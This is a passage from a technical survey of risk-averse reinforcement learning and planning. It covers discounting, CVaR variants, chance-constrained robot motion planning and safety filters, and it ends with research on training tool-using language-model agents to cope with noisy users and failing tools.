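Time inconsistency can also arise without risk if the discount weight differs from the usual γᵗ. People often discount more steeply in the near future than in the far future, which hyperbolic discounting describes with the weight 1/(1 + kt). With k = 1 and t in days, an agent prefers 1 dollar today to 1.10 dollars tomorrow, but prefers 1.10 dollars in 366 days to 1 dollar in 365. Once 365 days have passed, it will prefer the 1 dollar.

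Moghimi and colleagues combine general discounting with risk measures. They track the rewards so far, as Bäuerle and Ott did, and also tell the policy how much time has passed. In a small grid world they computed the best of six targets, each with two equally likely payoffs (the fourth pays 20 for certain):

| Objective | Best target, γ = 0.8 | Best target, hyperbolic with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 70 or 0, after 4 moves | 40 or 0, after 2 moves |
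| Entropic, β = −0.5 | 40 or 10, after 6 moves | 70 or 20, after 10 moves |
| Entropic, β = −1.5 | 20 for certain, after 8 moves | 40 or 30, after 12 moves |

Switching to hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target and both risk-averse agents choose more distant ones. A designer who sets γ for convenience, such as to stabilise training, may therefore also change how much risk the agent takes.

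Moghimi and colleagues then tested time consistency on 50 Atari games. They compared their method with a 2019 method by Fedus and colleagues, which learns values under several ordinary discount factors and mixes them with fixed weights to approximate hyperbolic discounting. Because the weights are fixed, the agent in effect treats every step as the first. Moghimi and colleagues let the weights change with time, so that the agent keeps following the objective it had at the start. After 40 million frames and with three random seeds per game, their version did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18% and a mean of 40%. It also beat a time-inconsistent agent that observed the time, so the extra input does not explain the whole gain. Both methods use hyperbolic discounting, so the results are not evidence that it beats ordinary discounting.

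### Tasks without end

Some agents, such as controllers for power grids or warehouses, never finish an episode. They run until someone switches them off, and the environment may change in the meantime. Rojas and Lee (2025) argue in *Ergodic Risk Measures* that neither static nor nested measures suit such tasks. A static measure needs a fixed horizon. If the horizon is finite, the measure ignores everything after it, and if it is infinite, the agent needs unlimited memory.

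Rojas and Lee's case against nested measures is weaker. They argue that time consistency stops new observations from changing how risky one option is relative to another, so the agent cannot adapt. But the ordinary average is also nested and time-consistent, and an agent that maximises it still changes its route when it sees a traffic jam ahead. Time consistency forbids a change of preference only if the agent could have predicted that it would make that change whatever it observed. Their argument is stronger where the agent's model or its attitude to risk changes in ways it did not foresee, since a nested value is computed as if both will stay fixed.

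One proposal is to use ergodic risk measures, which an agent can estimate accurately at any time from a recent, finite stretch of experience. The main example is the long-run average of the CVaR of each step's reward. This measure requires an environment whose long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where the agent started. The approach was tested on two tasks far simpler than controlling a power grid. In the first, a toy task with two states, the agent moved from one state to the other when its risk level changed from neutral to averse. In the second, it kept finding the state with the better CVaR as the reward distributions changed.

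Per-step CVaR differs from the CVaR of a return. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, point out that per-step CVaR does not distinguish isolated bad periods from clusters. A courier that hits a traffic jam every tenth day has the same per-step CVaR as one that hits jams on 36 consecutive days each year, although the second may lose all its customers in those 36 days. Per-step CVaR suits costs that do not build on each other, such as the price of electricity bought each hour.

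Their algorithm learns from one continuous run. At each step it adjusts an estimate v of the cost that marks off the worst tail, updates the value of the action it took, and shifts the policy slightly towards the best-looking action. For the worst 10% of costs, it uses the adjusted cost

v + (C − v)⁺ / 0.1,

where C is the cost of the step. Its average equals the CVaR when v is correct. The policy has to change slowly because every change also moves the correct v. The convergence guarantee is only local, meaning that the policy converges if it gets close enough to a good one late enough in training.

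Wang and colleagues compared their algorithm with RED, an earlier algorithm by Rojas and Lee, on a machine that wears out through six states and costs 15 to replace. After a million steps, their algorithm had the best policy in all 30 runs and RED had it in 28. With heavier-tailed costs, the counts were 30 and 29. But the initial values already favoured the best policy, so the test mostly measured whether the algorithms drifted away from it. With three other sets of initial values and different settings, both algorithms found the best policy every time.

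In a second test, on a battery that stores renewable energy, the algorithm found the best policy in all 30 runs after a long enough warm-up. That policy also had the lowest average cost of all those considered, so the test doesn't show that the algorithm can accept a higher average cost in return for safety. It does show that how CVaR is defined matters. The best policy cycles through three storage levels, and the CVaR of all its costs taken together is 18.41. Averaging the separate CVaRs for each level gives only 13.66, because most of the worst costs fall at particular points in the cycle.

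### How many episodes a rare event needs

All these methods assume that the agent has encountered the bad outcomes. If an event has probability p per episode, the chance of seeing it at least once in n episodes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, this chance reaches 95% after about 3,000 episodes. If an agent completes 3,000 episodes without an accident, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of an accident is below about 0.001 per episode.

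One occurrence is also not enough to learn from. To estimate the probability to within about 10%, the agent needs roughly 100 occurrences, or 100,000 episodes, and if the policy changes during training, the older episodes may no longer be representative. Two in three batches of 400 episodes, the size Greenberg and colleagues used, would contain no such event.

Long horizons make tail risk harder to estimate with a static measure, which uses only one return per episode, however many steps the episode has. A fault with a one-in-a-million chance per step occurs in about one in a thousand episodes of 1,000 steps, so 3,000 episodes, or 3 million steps, would contain about three such faults on average. Per-step measures get an observation from every step. A run of a million steps gives them about 100,000 observations from the worst tenth, although neighbouring steps are often similar and so add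 less information than independent ones.

Sampling harder conditions more often, as Greenberg and colleagues did, can reduce the number of episodes an agent needs to encounter a rare event. If the designer raises the event's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 per episode, the agent needs only 29 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This works only for events that the designer has thought of and can simulate.

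## Planning routes under risk

Most of the agents described so far learn a policy by trial and error before deployment. A planner instead searches a model of its surroundings, such as a map with travel times, for a good course of action, often while the vehicle is already moving. It can use the same risk measures as a learning agent, but its choice also depends on whether it accounts for information the vehicle will gather along the way.

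### Fixed routes, replanning and policies

Suppose the courier passes a junction 5 minutes after leaving the depot on route B and can see the bridge from there. Crossing takes another 15 minutes if the bridge is clear and another 95 if it is jammed, while a side road always takes another 30.

On a fixed route, the courier follows a list of roads and waits through any traffic jam. With replanning, the courier starts on a fixed route but chooses again at the junction. A policy specifies the choice in advance for every situation, so here the courier crosses the bridge if it is clear and takes the side road if not.

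| Plan | Average | CVaR at α = 0.5 | Worst trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Route B, fixed | −28 | −36 | −100 |
| Policy with the side road | −21.5 | −23 | −35 |

Treating route B as fixed overstates its risk, because a sensible courier would not complete its worst trip. At α = 0.5, a planner that compares only fixed routes picks route A, and replanning can't correct this because route A does not pass the junction. A risk-neutral planner that replans does better by accident, because it picks route B for its average of −28 and then gets −21.5 by replanning.

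Full policies take a lot of computation. If a robot can make any of four observations at each of 20 steps, there are about a trillion possible histories to prepare for. Many vehicles therefore plan a fixed route, drive the first part and plan again.

### Stochastic shortest paths

The standard model for reaching a goal at the lowest average cost is the stochastic shortest-path problem. It is a Markov decision process with a goal state, a cost for every action and no discounting. The lowest average cost from state s satisfies

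V(s) = min over a: c(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) V(s′), with V(goal) = 0.

Suppose a robot can either drive up a slippery ramp, where each attempt takes a minute and succeeds with probability 0.25, or take a 5-minute detour. The expected time V to get up the ramp satisfies V = 1 + 0.75V, so V = 4 minutes. The expected remaining time is the same after every failure, so a robot that minimizes expected time keeps trying the ramp however often it fails.

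Without a discount factor, the equation needs other conditions to have a meaningful solution. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis showed in 1991 that the solution is unique if some policy is certain to reach the goal from every state and if every policy that might never reach it has infinite cost from at least one state.

A robot that can crash may have no policy that is certain to reach the goal. The designer can set a penalty for crashing, say 1,000 minutes, but the planner will then choose a route with a 2% risk of crashing if it saves more than 20 minutes. The designer can instead use a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a crash.

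### Dividing a collision allowance

A chance constraint sets an upper limit Δ on the probability that something goes wrong anywhere on the route:

maximise E[G], subject to P(a collision at any step) ≤ Δ.

The probability of a collision over a whole route is hard to compute, because whether the robot collides at one step can depend on what happened at the others. Planners often use the union bound (Boole's inequality), by which this probability is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate steps. If the allowance is 1% over 50 steps, an even split gives each step 0.02%, and a route that keeps to this limit at every step satisfies the constraint. *Tight Collision Probability for UAV Motion Planning in Uncertain Environment* (2023) splits the allowance evenly for drones.

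How much of the risk allowance goes unused depends on how the step risks are related. Suppose a robot drives along a wall for 50 steps, and the error in its estimated position has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm. To keep the risk at 0.02% per step, it needs a clearance of 35 cm. If the errors at different steps are independent, the total collision probability is 0.995%, so almost all of the 1% allowance is used. But if a misaligned sensor causes the same error at every step, the total is only 0.02%, and a clearance of 23 cm would have been enough to stay within the allowance.

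*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) calls the excess caution very small for limits below 1%, on the assumption that a collision at one step does not usually imply collisions at others. This assumption fails for the robot with the misaligned sensor. Excess caution also grows with the number of time steps, as *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) notes about a planner of this kind. If the robot planned the same drive in 500 shorter steps, it would keep 41 cm from the wall.

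An even split is also wasteful when only part of the route is dangerous. If two of the 50 steps pass through a doorway and the others cross open ground, the doorway steps can each have a 0.5% risk, which reduces the clearance they need to 26 cm. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) credits Ono and Williams with the idea of allocating risk to separate constraints. Their algorithm repeatedly moves allowance from steps that don't need it to steps that use all of theirs, but it has to start from a route that meets every limit. The 2018 method gives the spare allowance to steps that exceed their limits, so it can also repair an unacceptable route.

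Optimising the route and the split of the risk allowance together is harder because the problem becomes non-convex, and a solver can return a poor solution. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) shows how to use less of the allowance without extra optimisation. To avoid a rectangular obstacle, a robot only has to be on the outer side of one of its four edges, so the planner can set the risk allowance for the other three to zero.

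Another option is to plan with a looser risk limit and check the result. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2023) runs several planners in parallel with different limits, estimates the risk of each finished plan, and uses the least cautious plan whose estimated risk is within the original limit.

### Replanning with a partly spent allowance

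Suppose the robot has a total risk limit of 1% and plans to take a 0.6% risk at the doorway and the other 0.4% afterwards. If it gets through the doorway safely and then allows itself another 1% when it replans, its total risk, calculated from the start, is 0.6% + 0.994 × 1%, or about 1.6%. A robot that takes a 1% risk on each of ten successive plans has a total risk of about 9.6%. To keep to the original limit, the robot has to subtract the risk it has already taken, even though nothing went wrong.

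Strict deduction can leave the robot stranded. Suppose the corridor beyond the doorway is closed one day in ten, and the only detour has a 1% risk of collision. A robot with only 0.4% left cannot take the detour and has to stop. A policy could instead allow a 1% risk on days when the corridor is closed and 0.33% on other days, which averages 0.4%. Like the courier's morning plan for a storm, this policy is not time-consistent, because a robot that applied the 0.4% limit again at the closed corridor would reject the detour.

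### Scoring commands on sampled futures

A robot among moving people needs a new plan several times a second. Han and Zhu (2026), in *RCSP*, deal with commands that are safe now but commit the robot to a passage that is about to close. At each control step, their planner does the following:

1. It keeps a weight for each of several simple guesses about how nearby obstacles move, such as standing still, keeping a constant speed or giving way, and raises the weights of guesses that predicted the latest observation well.
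2. It draws possible futures for the obstacles according to these weights.
3. It simulates each available command in each future, and records the progress R towards the goal and the risk G, which is higher when the robot comes closer to an obstacle.
4. It picks the command with the highest score, average R − λ × CVaR of G, where CVaR averages the largest risks and λ sets their weight.
5. A safety filter checks the clearance over the next few moments and can replace the command.

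Suppose entering a doorway makes 1 unit of progress and waiting makes 0.4. The planner samples 20 futures, λ is 1, and G is 1 if someone blocks the doorway and 0 otherwise. If someone blocks it in one future, entering scores 0.95 with the average risk, 0.5 with CVaR at α = 0.1, and 0 with the worst case, so only the worst-case planner waits. If someone blocks it in two futures, the CVaR score also drops to 0 and the CVaR planner waits too, but the average-risk planner still enters. Han and Zhu prefer CVaR to the worst case because a single freak sample can make a worst-case planner brake, hesitate or take a long detour.

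In two simulated bottlenecks with 30 runs each, the full method reached the goal every time. It reached the goal in 59 of the 60 runs when average risk replaced CVaR, but in only 11 when the safety filter was removed. Most of the benefit therefore came from combining sampled futures with the filter, and very little came from CVaR. The method took about half a second to choose a command.

An imitation of DWA, an established local planner, collided in all 60 runs. On a public benchmark that used the maintained version of DWA, the new method succeeded in 80% of runs, compared with 96.7% for DWA and 93.3% for TEB, another established planner. However, the new method stopped within 45 cm of the target in every run, while DWA and TEB did so less than a third of the time. All the tests were in simulation.

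### Tree search with distributions

Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used to play Go, looks further ahead. It grows a tree of possible actions and outcomes by running simulated episodes from the current state, and usually stores the average return of each action. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, store a distribution instead. Each simulated episode works as follows:

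1. In each state, the program draws a plausible version of every action's distribution, computes its CVaR, adds a bonus for actions it has tried less often, and takes the action with the highest total.
2. When it reaches a new state, it finishes the episode with a simple fixed policy.
3. On the way back up, it adds the reward plus the estimated value of the next state to the distribution of each action it took.

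A state's value is the average of its actions' CVaRs, weighted by how often the search has tried each action. If it has tried one action 90 times, with a CVaR of −30, and another 10 times, with a CVaR of −36, the state's value is −30.6. With more episodes, the estimate approaches the nested CVaR. Trinh and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n episodes, apart from errors due to rounding or compressing the distributions.

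They tested one version that stores returns on a grid and one that stores them as weighted points. Each of 50 searches per task ended with 200 test episodes. The pairs give the CVaR of the return and the average number of disasters in those 200 episodes:

| Task | Ordinary search (UCT) | Grid | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure, α = 0.25 | −10.0 / 119.8 | 2.0 / 0 | 2.0 / 0 |
| Road network, α = 0.05 | −31.7 / 2.8 | −31.4 / 3.4 | −28.2 / 0 |
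| Windy shortcut, α = 0.05 | −14.6 / 8.1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Betting, α = 0.25 | −16.0 / 21.1 | −5.6 / 2.0 | −13.7 / 8.5 |

In the road network, a stretch of street costs 2, 3 or 5 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, while a stretch of lane always costs 4. Seven stretches of street would cost 23.8 on average, but about 31 in the worst 5% of trips. Seven stretches of lane would cost exactly 28. The figures of 31 and 28 are close to the CVaRs of ordinary search and the weighted-points version, respectively, which suggests that the cautious planner's routes cost about 4 more on average but about 3 less on the worst trips.

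The trade-off is more extreme in the treasure task, where the safe choice gives a reward of 2 and the risky one gives 500 with probability 0.4 and −10 otherwise, for an average of 194. Few people would want the cautious planner's safe choice here. Trinh and colleagues compared their planners only with ones that maximise the average or something close to it, on tasks designed to separate that objective from CVaR. The results show that the planners succeed at optimising for CVaR, but not that they do so better than other risk-averse planners.

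### Planning without knowing the current state

A robot often doesn't know exactly where it is or what is around the corner. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and updates it after each observation. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, apply CVaR to this belief at each step:

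V(b) = min over a: CVaR of c(x, a) at level α + γ E[V(b′)],

where x is the unknown state, drawn from the belief b, and b′ is the next belief. Because costs are bad, CVaR here averages the highest ones. The future keeps its ordinary average, so existing planners need only a new cost calculation, and the caution doesn't compound as it does with nested CVaR.

Suppose a robot estimates a 90% chance that the floor ahead is solid. Driving on carries no penalty if the floor is solid and a penalty of 100 if it isn't. The average penalty is 10, but the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100, so the robot will accept a penalty of 15 to look first. It would do so even if it had to drive on regardless of what it saw, because after looking it faces a penalty of 0 nine times out of ten and 100 otherwise, which averages 10. The method can therefore lead the robot to gather information that has no effect on its actions.

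Pariente and Indelman added this cost to two existing tree-search planners, PFT-DPW and POMCPOW, and ran each version for 500 simulated episodes per task at α = 0.1. In a pursuit game with two danger zones, the average number of steps in danger fell from 4.03 to 0.04 with POMCPOW, and the robot still reached its goal every time. Entering a zone gave a reward of +10 with probability 0.9 and −90 otherwise, so avoiding it gave up no reward on average.

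In another task, the robot had to push an object past an obstacle:

| Planner | Collisions per episode | Goal reached | Collisions per goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFT-DPW, ordinary | 2.83 | 68% | 4.2 |
| PFT-DPW, per-step CVaR | 1.78 | 27% | 6.6 |
| PFT-DPW, nested CVaR | 3.60 | 59% | 6.1 |
| POMCPOW, ordinary | 2.79 | 64% | 4.4 |
| POMCPOW, per-step CVaR | 1.66 | 33% | 5.0 |
| POMCPOW, nested CVaR | 2.18 | 71% | 3.1 |

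The per-step measure cut collisions by about 40%, but the robot reached the goal only half as often or less. Pariente and Indelman attribute this to the route, which passes close to the obstacle, so the cautious robot detours or gives up. They regard this behavior as a consequence of the chosen α. But if someone has to repeat the failed pushes until they succeed, the last column matters more, and the per-step versions did worse there than the ordinary planners. With POMCPOW, nested CVaR did better than ordinary planning on both collisions and goals, but with PFT-DPW it did worse on both.

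### Safety filters

A safety filter changes a planner's or policy's command as little as possible to keep the robot safe. Many filters use a control barrier function h, a number that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −κh,

with κ above 0. If h is the distance to a wall in metres and κ is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s from 2 metres away, but only at 0.5 m/s from half a metre.

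Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a filter only during training. It corrects unsafe actions in the simulator, and an extra reward teaches the policy to propose actions that need no correction. After training, a real humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. Omitting the filter saves computation on the robot, but nothing checks the policy's commands in an unfamiliar situation.

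Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiffCVaR*, keep the filter and let the policy adjust it. Because obstacles move unpredictably, the quantity H = (rate of change of h) + κh is uncertain. For each way an obstacle might move, the filter requires that the CVaR of H at level β is not negative. If H has a normal distribution, this means

average of H ≥ k × standard deviation of H, with k = φ(Φ⁻¹(β))/β,

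where φ is the standard normal density. At β = 0.5, k is 0.8, and at β = 0.05 it is 2.06. The policy outputs a command, a β for each nearby obstacle and an extra safety margin. Training passes gradients through the filter, so the policy learns how its choices affect the final command.

The test was a simulated square, 12 metres on each side, with 20 moving obstacles. Plain reinforcement learning reached the goal in 58.2% of 500 episodes, and adding a filter after training raised this to 65.0%. With a network that represents the obstacles as a graph, the results were:

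| Risk level β | Safety margin | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | 97.0% |
| Fixed | Learned | 92.0% |
| Learned | Fixed | 85.4% |
| Fixed | Fixed | 84.8% |
| No filter | No filter | 80.4% |

The learned margin contributed more than the learned risk level, which made little difference without the margin. It is unclear how much the full method lengthens trips, because the paper gives its average successful trip as 6.9 seconds in one comparison and 14.4 in another. With 30 obstacles, the full method succeeded in 88.2% of episodes, compared with 42.4% for reinforcement learning alone, but its successful trips took almost three times as long. The filter also received the true probabilities of the obstacles' movements from the simulator, whereas a real robot would have to estimate them.

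### Learned terrain risk on real robots

In off-road driving, the uncertainty is often about the ground. EVORA (Cai et al., 2024) trains a network on data from a robot's own driving. For the terrain ahead, the network predicts a distribution of traction, meaning the fraction of the commanded speed that the robot achieves. The planner then simulates routes using the average traction over the worst part of that distribution, and penalises terrain unlike anything in the training data.

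Suppose a robot commanded to drive at 2 m/s can cross 20 metres of grass or take 30 metres of gravel. Traction, the fraction of the commanded speed that the robot achieves, is 0.95 on gravel. On grass it is 0.9 with probability 0.7 and 0.3 otherwise. If the planner uses the average traction on grass, 0.72, it estimates 13.9 seconds for the grass and 15.8 for the gravel, so it chooses the grass. But the true average time on grass is 17.8 seconds, because a crossing at low traction takes 33.3 seconds. If the planner instead uses the CVaR of the traction at α = 0.5, which is the average over the worst half of outcomes, the traction is 0.54 and the estimate for grass rises to 18.5 seconds, so it correctly chooses the gravel.

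Cai and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on real wheeled and four-legged robots. It navigated better than planners that assumed either no slip or average traction, and better than one that applied the risk measure to the route's cost instead of to the traction.

### When every route looks dangerous

Predictions become less accurate further into the future. If a robot's estimate of a pedestrian's speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, the standard deviation of the predicted position is 0.3 metres after one second and 1.5 metres after five. To keep the risk at 0.02% per step, the robot would have to stay 5.3 metres from where it expects the pedestrian to be in five seconds. No route through a busy corridor can keep that distance, so the robot stops.

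In 2010, Trautman and Krause described the freezing robot problem, in which a robot stops in a crowd because its planner judges every route unsafe. They argued that better predictions of each person's path would not solve it, because a dense crowd may leave no gap even if the robot knows every path exactly. People get through because others make room for them, so the planner has to model how people will react to the robot.

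The robot sometimes freezes because it treats its plan as a fixed route, even though it will see where the pedestrian has gone long before the five seconds are up. Planning only a second ahead avoids this, but the robot can then enter a passage that is about to close, which is the failure Han and Zhu set out to prevent.

### Model errors and mismatched risk levels

A planner that compares many commands on a few sampled futures can pick one that looks safe only by luck, much as an offline agent can pick a road because its data happens to include no jams there. Testing the chosen command on new samples catches some of these errors, but not errors in the model that generates the samples.

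A risk level that works for choosing routes may be wrong for steering. At α = 0.1, a route planner evaluates the worst tenth of trips, while a steering controller might evaluate the worst tenth of outcomes over the next two seconds. Pariente and Indelman concede that their per-step measure can underestimate the risk of a whole trip when costs at different steps are strongly correlated.

A theorem for the filter of Wang and colleagues guarantees a 99% chance of no collision over 69 steps, or about 6.9 seconds, if the risk levels for all obstacles add up to at most 0.015% per step. In the experiments, they added up to 50%. Even the sharper version of the theorem, with the 50% split evenly over the three obstacles that the filter considers, then guarantees only about a 2 in 10 million chance of a safe trip. Yet the robot collided in 2.6% of episodes, so the formal per-step risk level was almost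 no guide to how safe it was. A designer has to set such a level by counting collisions and delays over complete trips.

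## Language-model agents trained with noise and risk

A language model becomes an agent when it can call tools, which are programs it runs by writing a structured request, for instance to search a list of restaurants or place an order. The model is the policy, its actions are tool calls and messages to the user, and its observations are the replies. Users can be vague and tools can fail, so an agent trained with clear requests and reliable tools may do much worse when deployed, much as a robot trained in simulation may do worse in the real world.

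### Learning from groups of attempts

Most of the work on such agents uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that does without a critic. The program gives the model the same task several times and lets it work through each attempt to the end. A checker then assigns each attempt a reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

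where rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If Aᵢ is positive, the update makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. A limit on each update keeps the policy from changing too fast.

Noise can slow learning just by making success rarer. Suppose an agent tries to order the same meal eight times. If it succeeds twice, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them. An agent that succeeds 12% of the time fails every attempt in about 36% of such groups. If noise halves its success rate to 6%, that share rises to about 61%.

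### Mixing clean and noisy attempts

In the usual training environments, simulated users explain clearly what they want and tools return the right answer. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to both. Before an attempt starts, a separate language model can rewrite the simulated user's behaviour so that the user is vague, changes their mind or adds irrelevant details. During the attempt, it can replace a tool's reply with an error, a truncated result, false information or an unnecessarily detailed result. The goal of the task stays the same, so the agent can still achieve it.

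Their method, NoisyAgent, makes 64 attempts at each task, disturbs at most half of them, and computes μ and σ separately for clean and noisy attempts. Suppose 24 of 32 clean attempts succeed and 8 of 32 noisy ones. In a single group, μ and σ would both be 0.5, so every success would have an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. Part of an attempt's score would then reflect whether the program had disturbed it, which the agent cannot control. With separate groups, the advantages are:

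| Attempt | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Noisy | +1.73 | −0.58 |

A success under noise now counts three times as much as a clean one, and a failure under noise counts a third as much.

Training starts without noise. For each type of noise, the program measures the gap between the success rates of clean and noisy attempts at the same tasks. When the gap falls below five percentage points, the program raises both the share of noisy attempts and the severity of the noise. OpenAI's robot hand learned on a similar schedule, except that the ranges of its randomized simulation settings widened when performance was high.

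An agent that fails nearly every task, with or without noise, has a small gap, so a small gap doesn't always mean that the agent handles noise well. Before training, the smaller of the two models in these experiments succeeded in 1.75% of a set of clean travel tasks and 0.75% of the noisy versions. If the training tasks were that hard, the rule could add noise before the agent had learned much.

### What the mixture achieved

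Chen and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which have about 8 and 32 billion parameters. They built NoisyAgent on GSPO, a version of GRPO that limits changes to the probability of a whole response instead of each word, so GSPO alone shows what the same method achieves without noise. For Qwen3-8B on food-delivery tasks, the average success rates were:

| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
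|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| GSPO, no noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Mixed attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| NoisyAgent | 21.50% | 22.25% |

Adding noise to every attempt removed most of the benefit of training, even on the noisy test. Mixing in clean attempts helped far more than the schedule, which added only 1.5 points under noise. None of these versions shows the effect of normalising groups separately on its own, because an agent trained with noise in every attempt has only one group.

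NoisyAgent scored 5.5 percentage points higher than GSPO under noise and one point higher without it. The scores are multiples of 0.25 points, which is consistent with 100 tasks and four attempts at each, so the one-point gain would be only four more successes in 400 attempts. But NoisyAgent beat GSPO on three kinds of customer-service task and three kinds of everyday-service task with both models, by 1.25 to 7 points under noise and by 0.5 to 3 points on clean tests.

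On noisy retail tasks, Qwen3-8B also made fewer tool calls after NoisyAgent than after GSPO (11.4 per episode instead of 13.7), but its output was about twice as long (4,248 tokens, which are words or parts of words, instead of 2,180). Chen and colleagues interpret this as clearer communication that saves tool calls. On clean tasks, where users were clear from the start, the output was also twice as long, though the number of tool calls hardly differed.

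The noisy tests come from AgentNoiseBench, and eight of NoisyAgent's twelve authors also worked on that benchmark. The benchmark and the training both divide noise into user noise and tool noise, so the results are better evidence of robustness to familiar kinds of noise than to unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their environments are synthetic and that real noise can be more complex and can change over time.

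Meituan, the Chinese delivery company where several of these researchers work, used the same approach on a much larger model of its own, LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, which has 560 billion parameters. Its ablation used VitaBench, which covers delivery, in-store services and travel, and τ²-Bench, which covers customer service:

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
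|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench, clean | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench, noisy | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| τ²-Bench, clean | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-Bench, noisy | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

Ordinary training improved the clean scores much more than the noisy ones. On VitaBench, the gap grew from 3.7 points to 15.3, and training with noise reduced it to 8.8. The pattern matches the results for the smaller models, though it isn't independent confirmation.

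### Typos, misleading tools and runtime errors

In *AgentRobustBench*, a separate group (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) took the idea from domain randomization in robotics. Their benchmark starts from 199 clean tasks in which the agent has to make the right tool call, and disturbs them in 22 ways. They traced each disturbance to a reported software fault or a published study. In one reported fault, a software kit for building agents froze when two servers offered tools with the same name.

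The disturbances fall into four groups. Across 21 models, the typical losses of accuracy were:

| What changes | Example | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A typo in the user's request | Under 5 points |
| Choice of tools | A second tool with the same name | 10 to 20 points |
| Advertised cost or speed | An expensive tool with "Budget" in its name | About 40 points |
| Execution | A tool that times out | About 30 points |

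Larger models were not reliably more robust. LoopTool, a family of models that learned tool use by reinforcement learning, lost 43 points to misleading cost and speed information at 8 billion parameters and 51 at 32 billion. It lost 30 and 40 points, respectively, to runtime errors.

To see whether training could help, Zhou and colleagues started from ToolRL, a public recipe that applies GRPO to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters. It uses 4,000 examples and rewards correct tool names and parameters. Their version, ToolRL-DR, keeps the code and settings but replaces every clean example with a disturbed one. They left out runtime errors, which happen only when a tool runs and so cannot appear in a fixed list of examples. The accuracies were:

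| Test | Before reinforcement learning | ToolRL | ToolRL-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks | 0.608 | 0.638 | 0.643 |
| All disturbed tasks | 0.390 | 0.404 | 0.463 |
| Wording | 0.594 | 0.618 | 0.634 |
| Choice of tools | 0.413 | 0.495 | 0.496 |
| Advertised cost or speed | 0.162 | 0.188 | 0.312 |
| Runtime errors | 0.371 | 0.323 | 0.412 |

The improvement from 0.404 to 0.463 is statistically clear. ToolRL-DR got one more of the 199 clean tasks right than ToolRL did, but a test with so few tasks could easily miss a loss of a few points in accuracy.

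The improvement on runtime errors is more surprising, because ToolRL-DR never trained on them. In this test, the agent's first tool call always returns an error, and the agent succeeds if it then makes the right call. Compared with clean tasks, accuracy dropped by 0.315 for ToolRL and 0.231 for ToolRL-DR, a loss about 27% smaller. ToolRL failed 808 times, and in 380 of those cases it made no second call, often telling the user to try again later. ToolRL-DR failed 702 times and made no second call in about 240. Wrong second calls rose from 428 to about 462, so some of the extra retries led to new mistakes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that training on confusing inputs made the agent more likely to retry.

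Before reinforcement learning, the model lost 0.237 to runtime errors (first column of the table), almost the same as ToolRL-DR. Ordinary training made the model more fragile to these errors, and training on disturbed examples may mainly have prevented that rather than improved on the original model. A model of the same size trained by imitation, copying correct calls from clean examples, did far worse and recovered from only about 2% of runtime errors.

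Robustness to one kind of disturbance carried over only partly to others. When the training set contained only changes in wording and in the choice of tools, accuracy on tests with misleading cost and speed information rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. It reached 30.3% when a training set of the same size also included such misleading information.

Disturbing every example did no harm here. A version with about half of the examples clean had almost the same accuracy on disturbed tasks, at 0.461. In the delivery experiment, however, noise in every attempt nearly ruined training. Task length is one likely reason for the difference. A ToolRL example requires one good response and gives partial credit, so the agent still gets useful feedback. A delivery task can require many steps, and a single false reply from a tool can spoil all of them.

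It is unclear how far the ToolRL-DR results generalise. Zhou and colleagues trained only a 3-billion-parameter model and tested it on single requests, not long conversations in which errors can build up. They also made the first tool call fail every time, which is a good way to compare models but doesn't show how often an agent would fail with tools that break only occasionally.

### Tool failures without safeguards

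In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much unreliable tools harm performance when training has neither a mixture of attempts nor a schedule. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to plan trips with six search tools. It had to satisfy every request about budget, meals and accommodation, and follow common-sense rules such as not inventing a hotel. During training, each tool call failed with a fixed probability between 0 and 10%, and after a failure the agent got a message that the tool was not available. All the tests used working tools.

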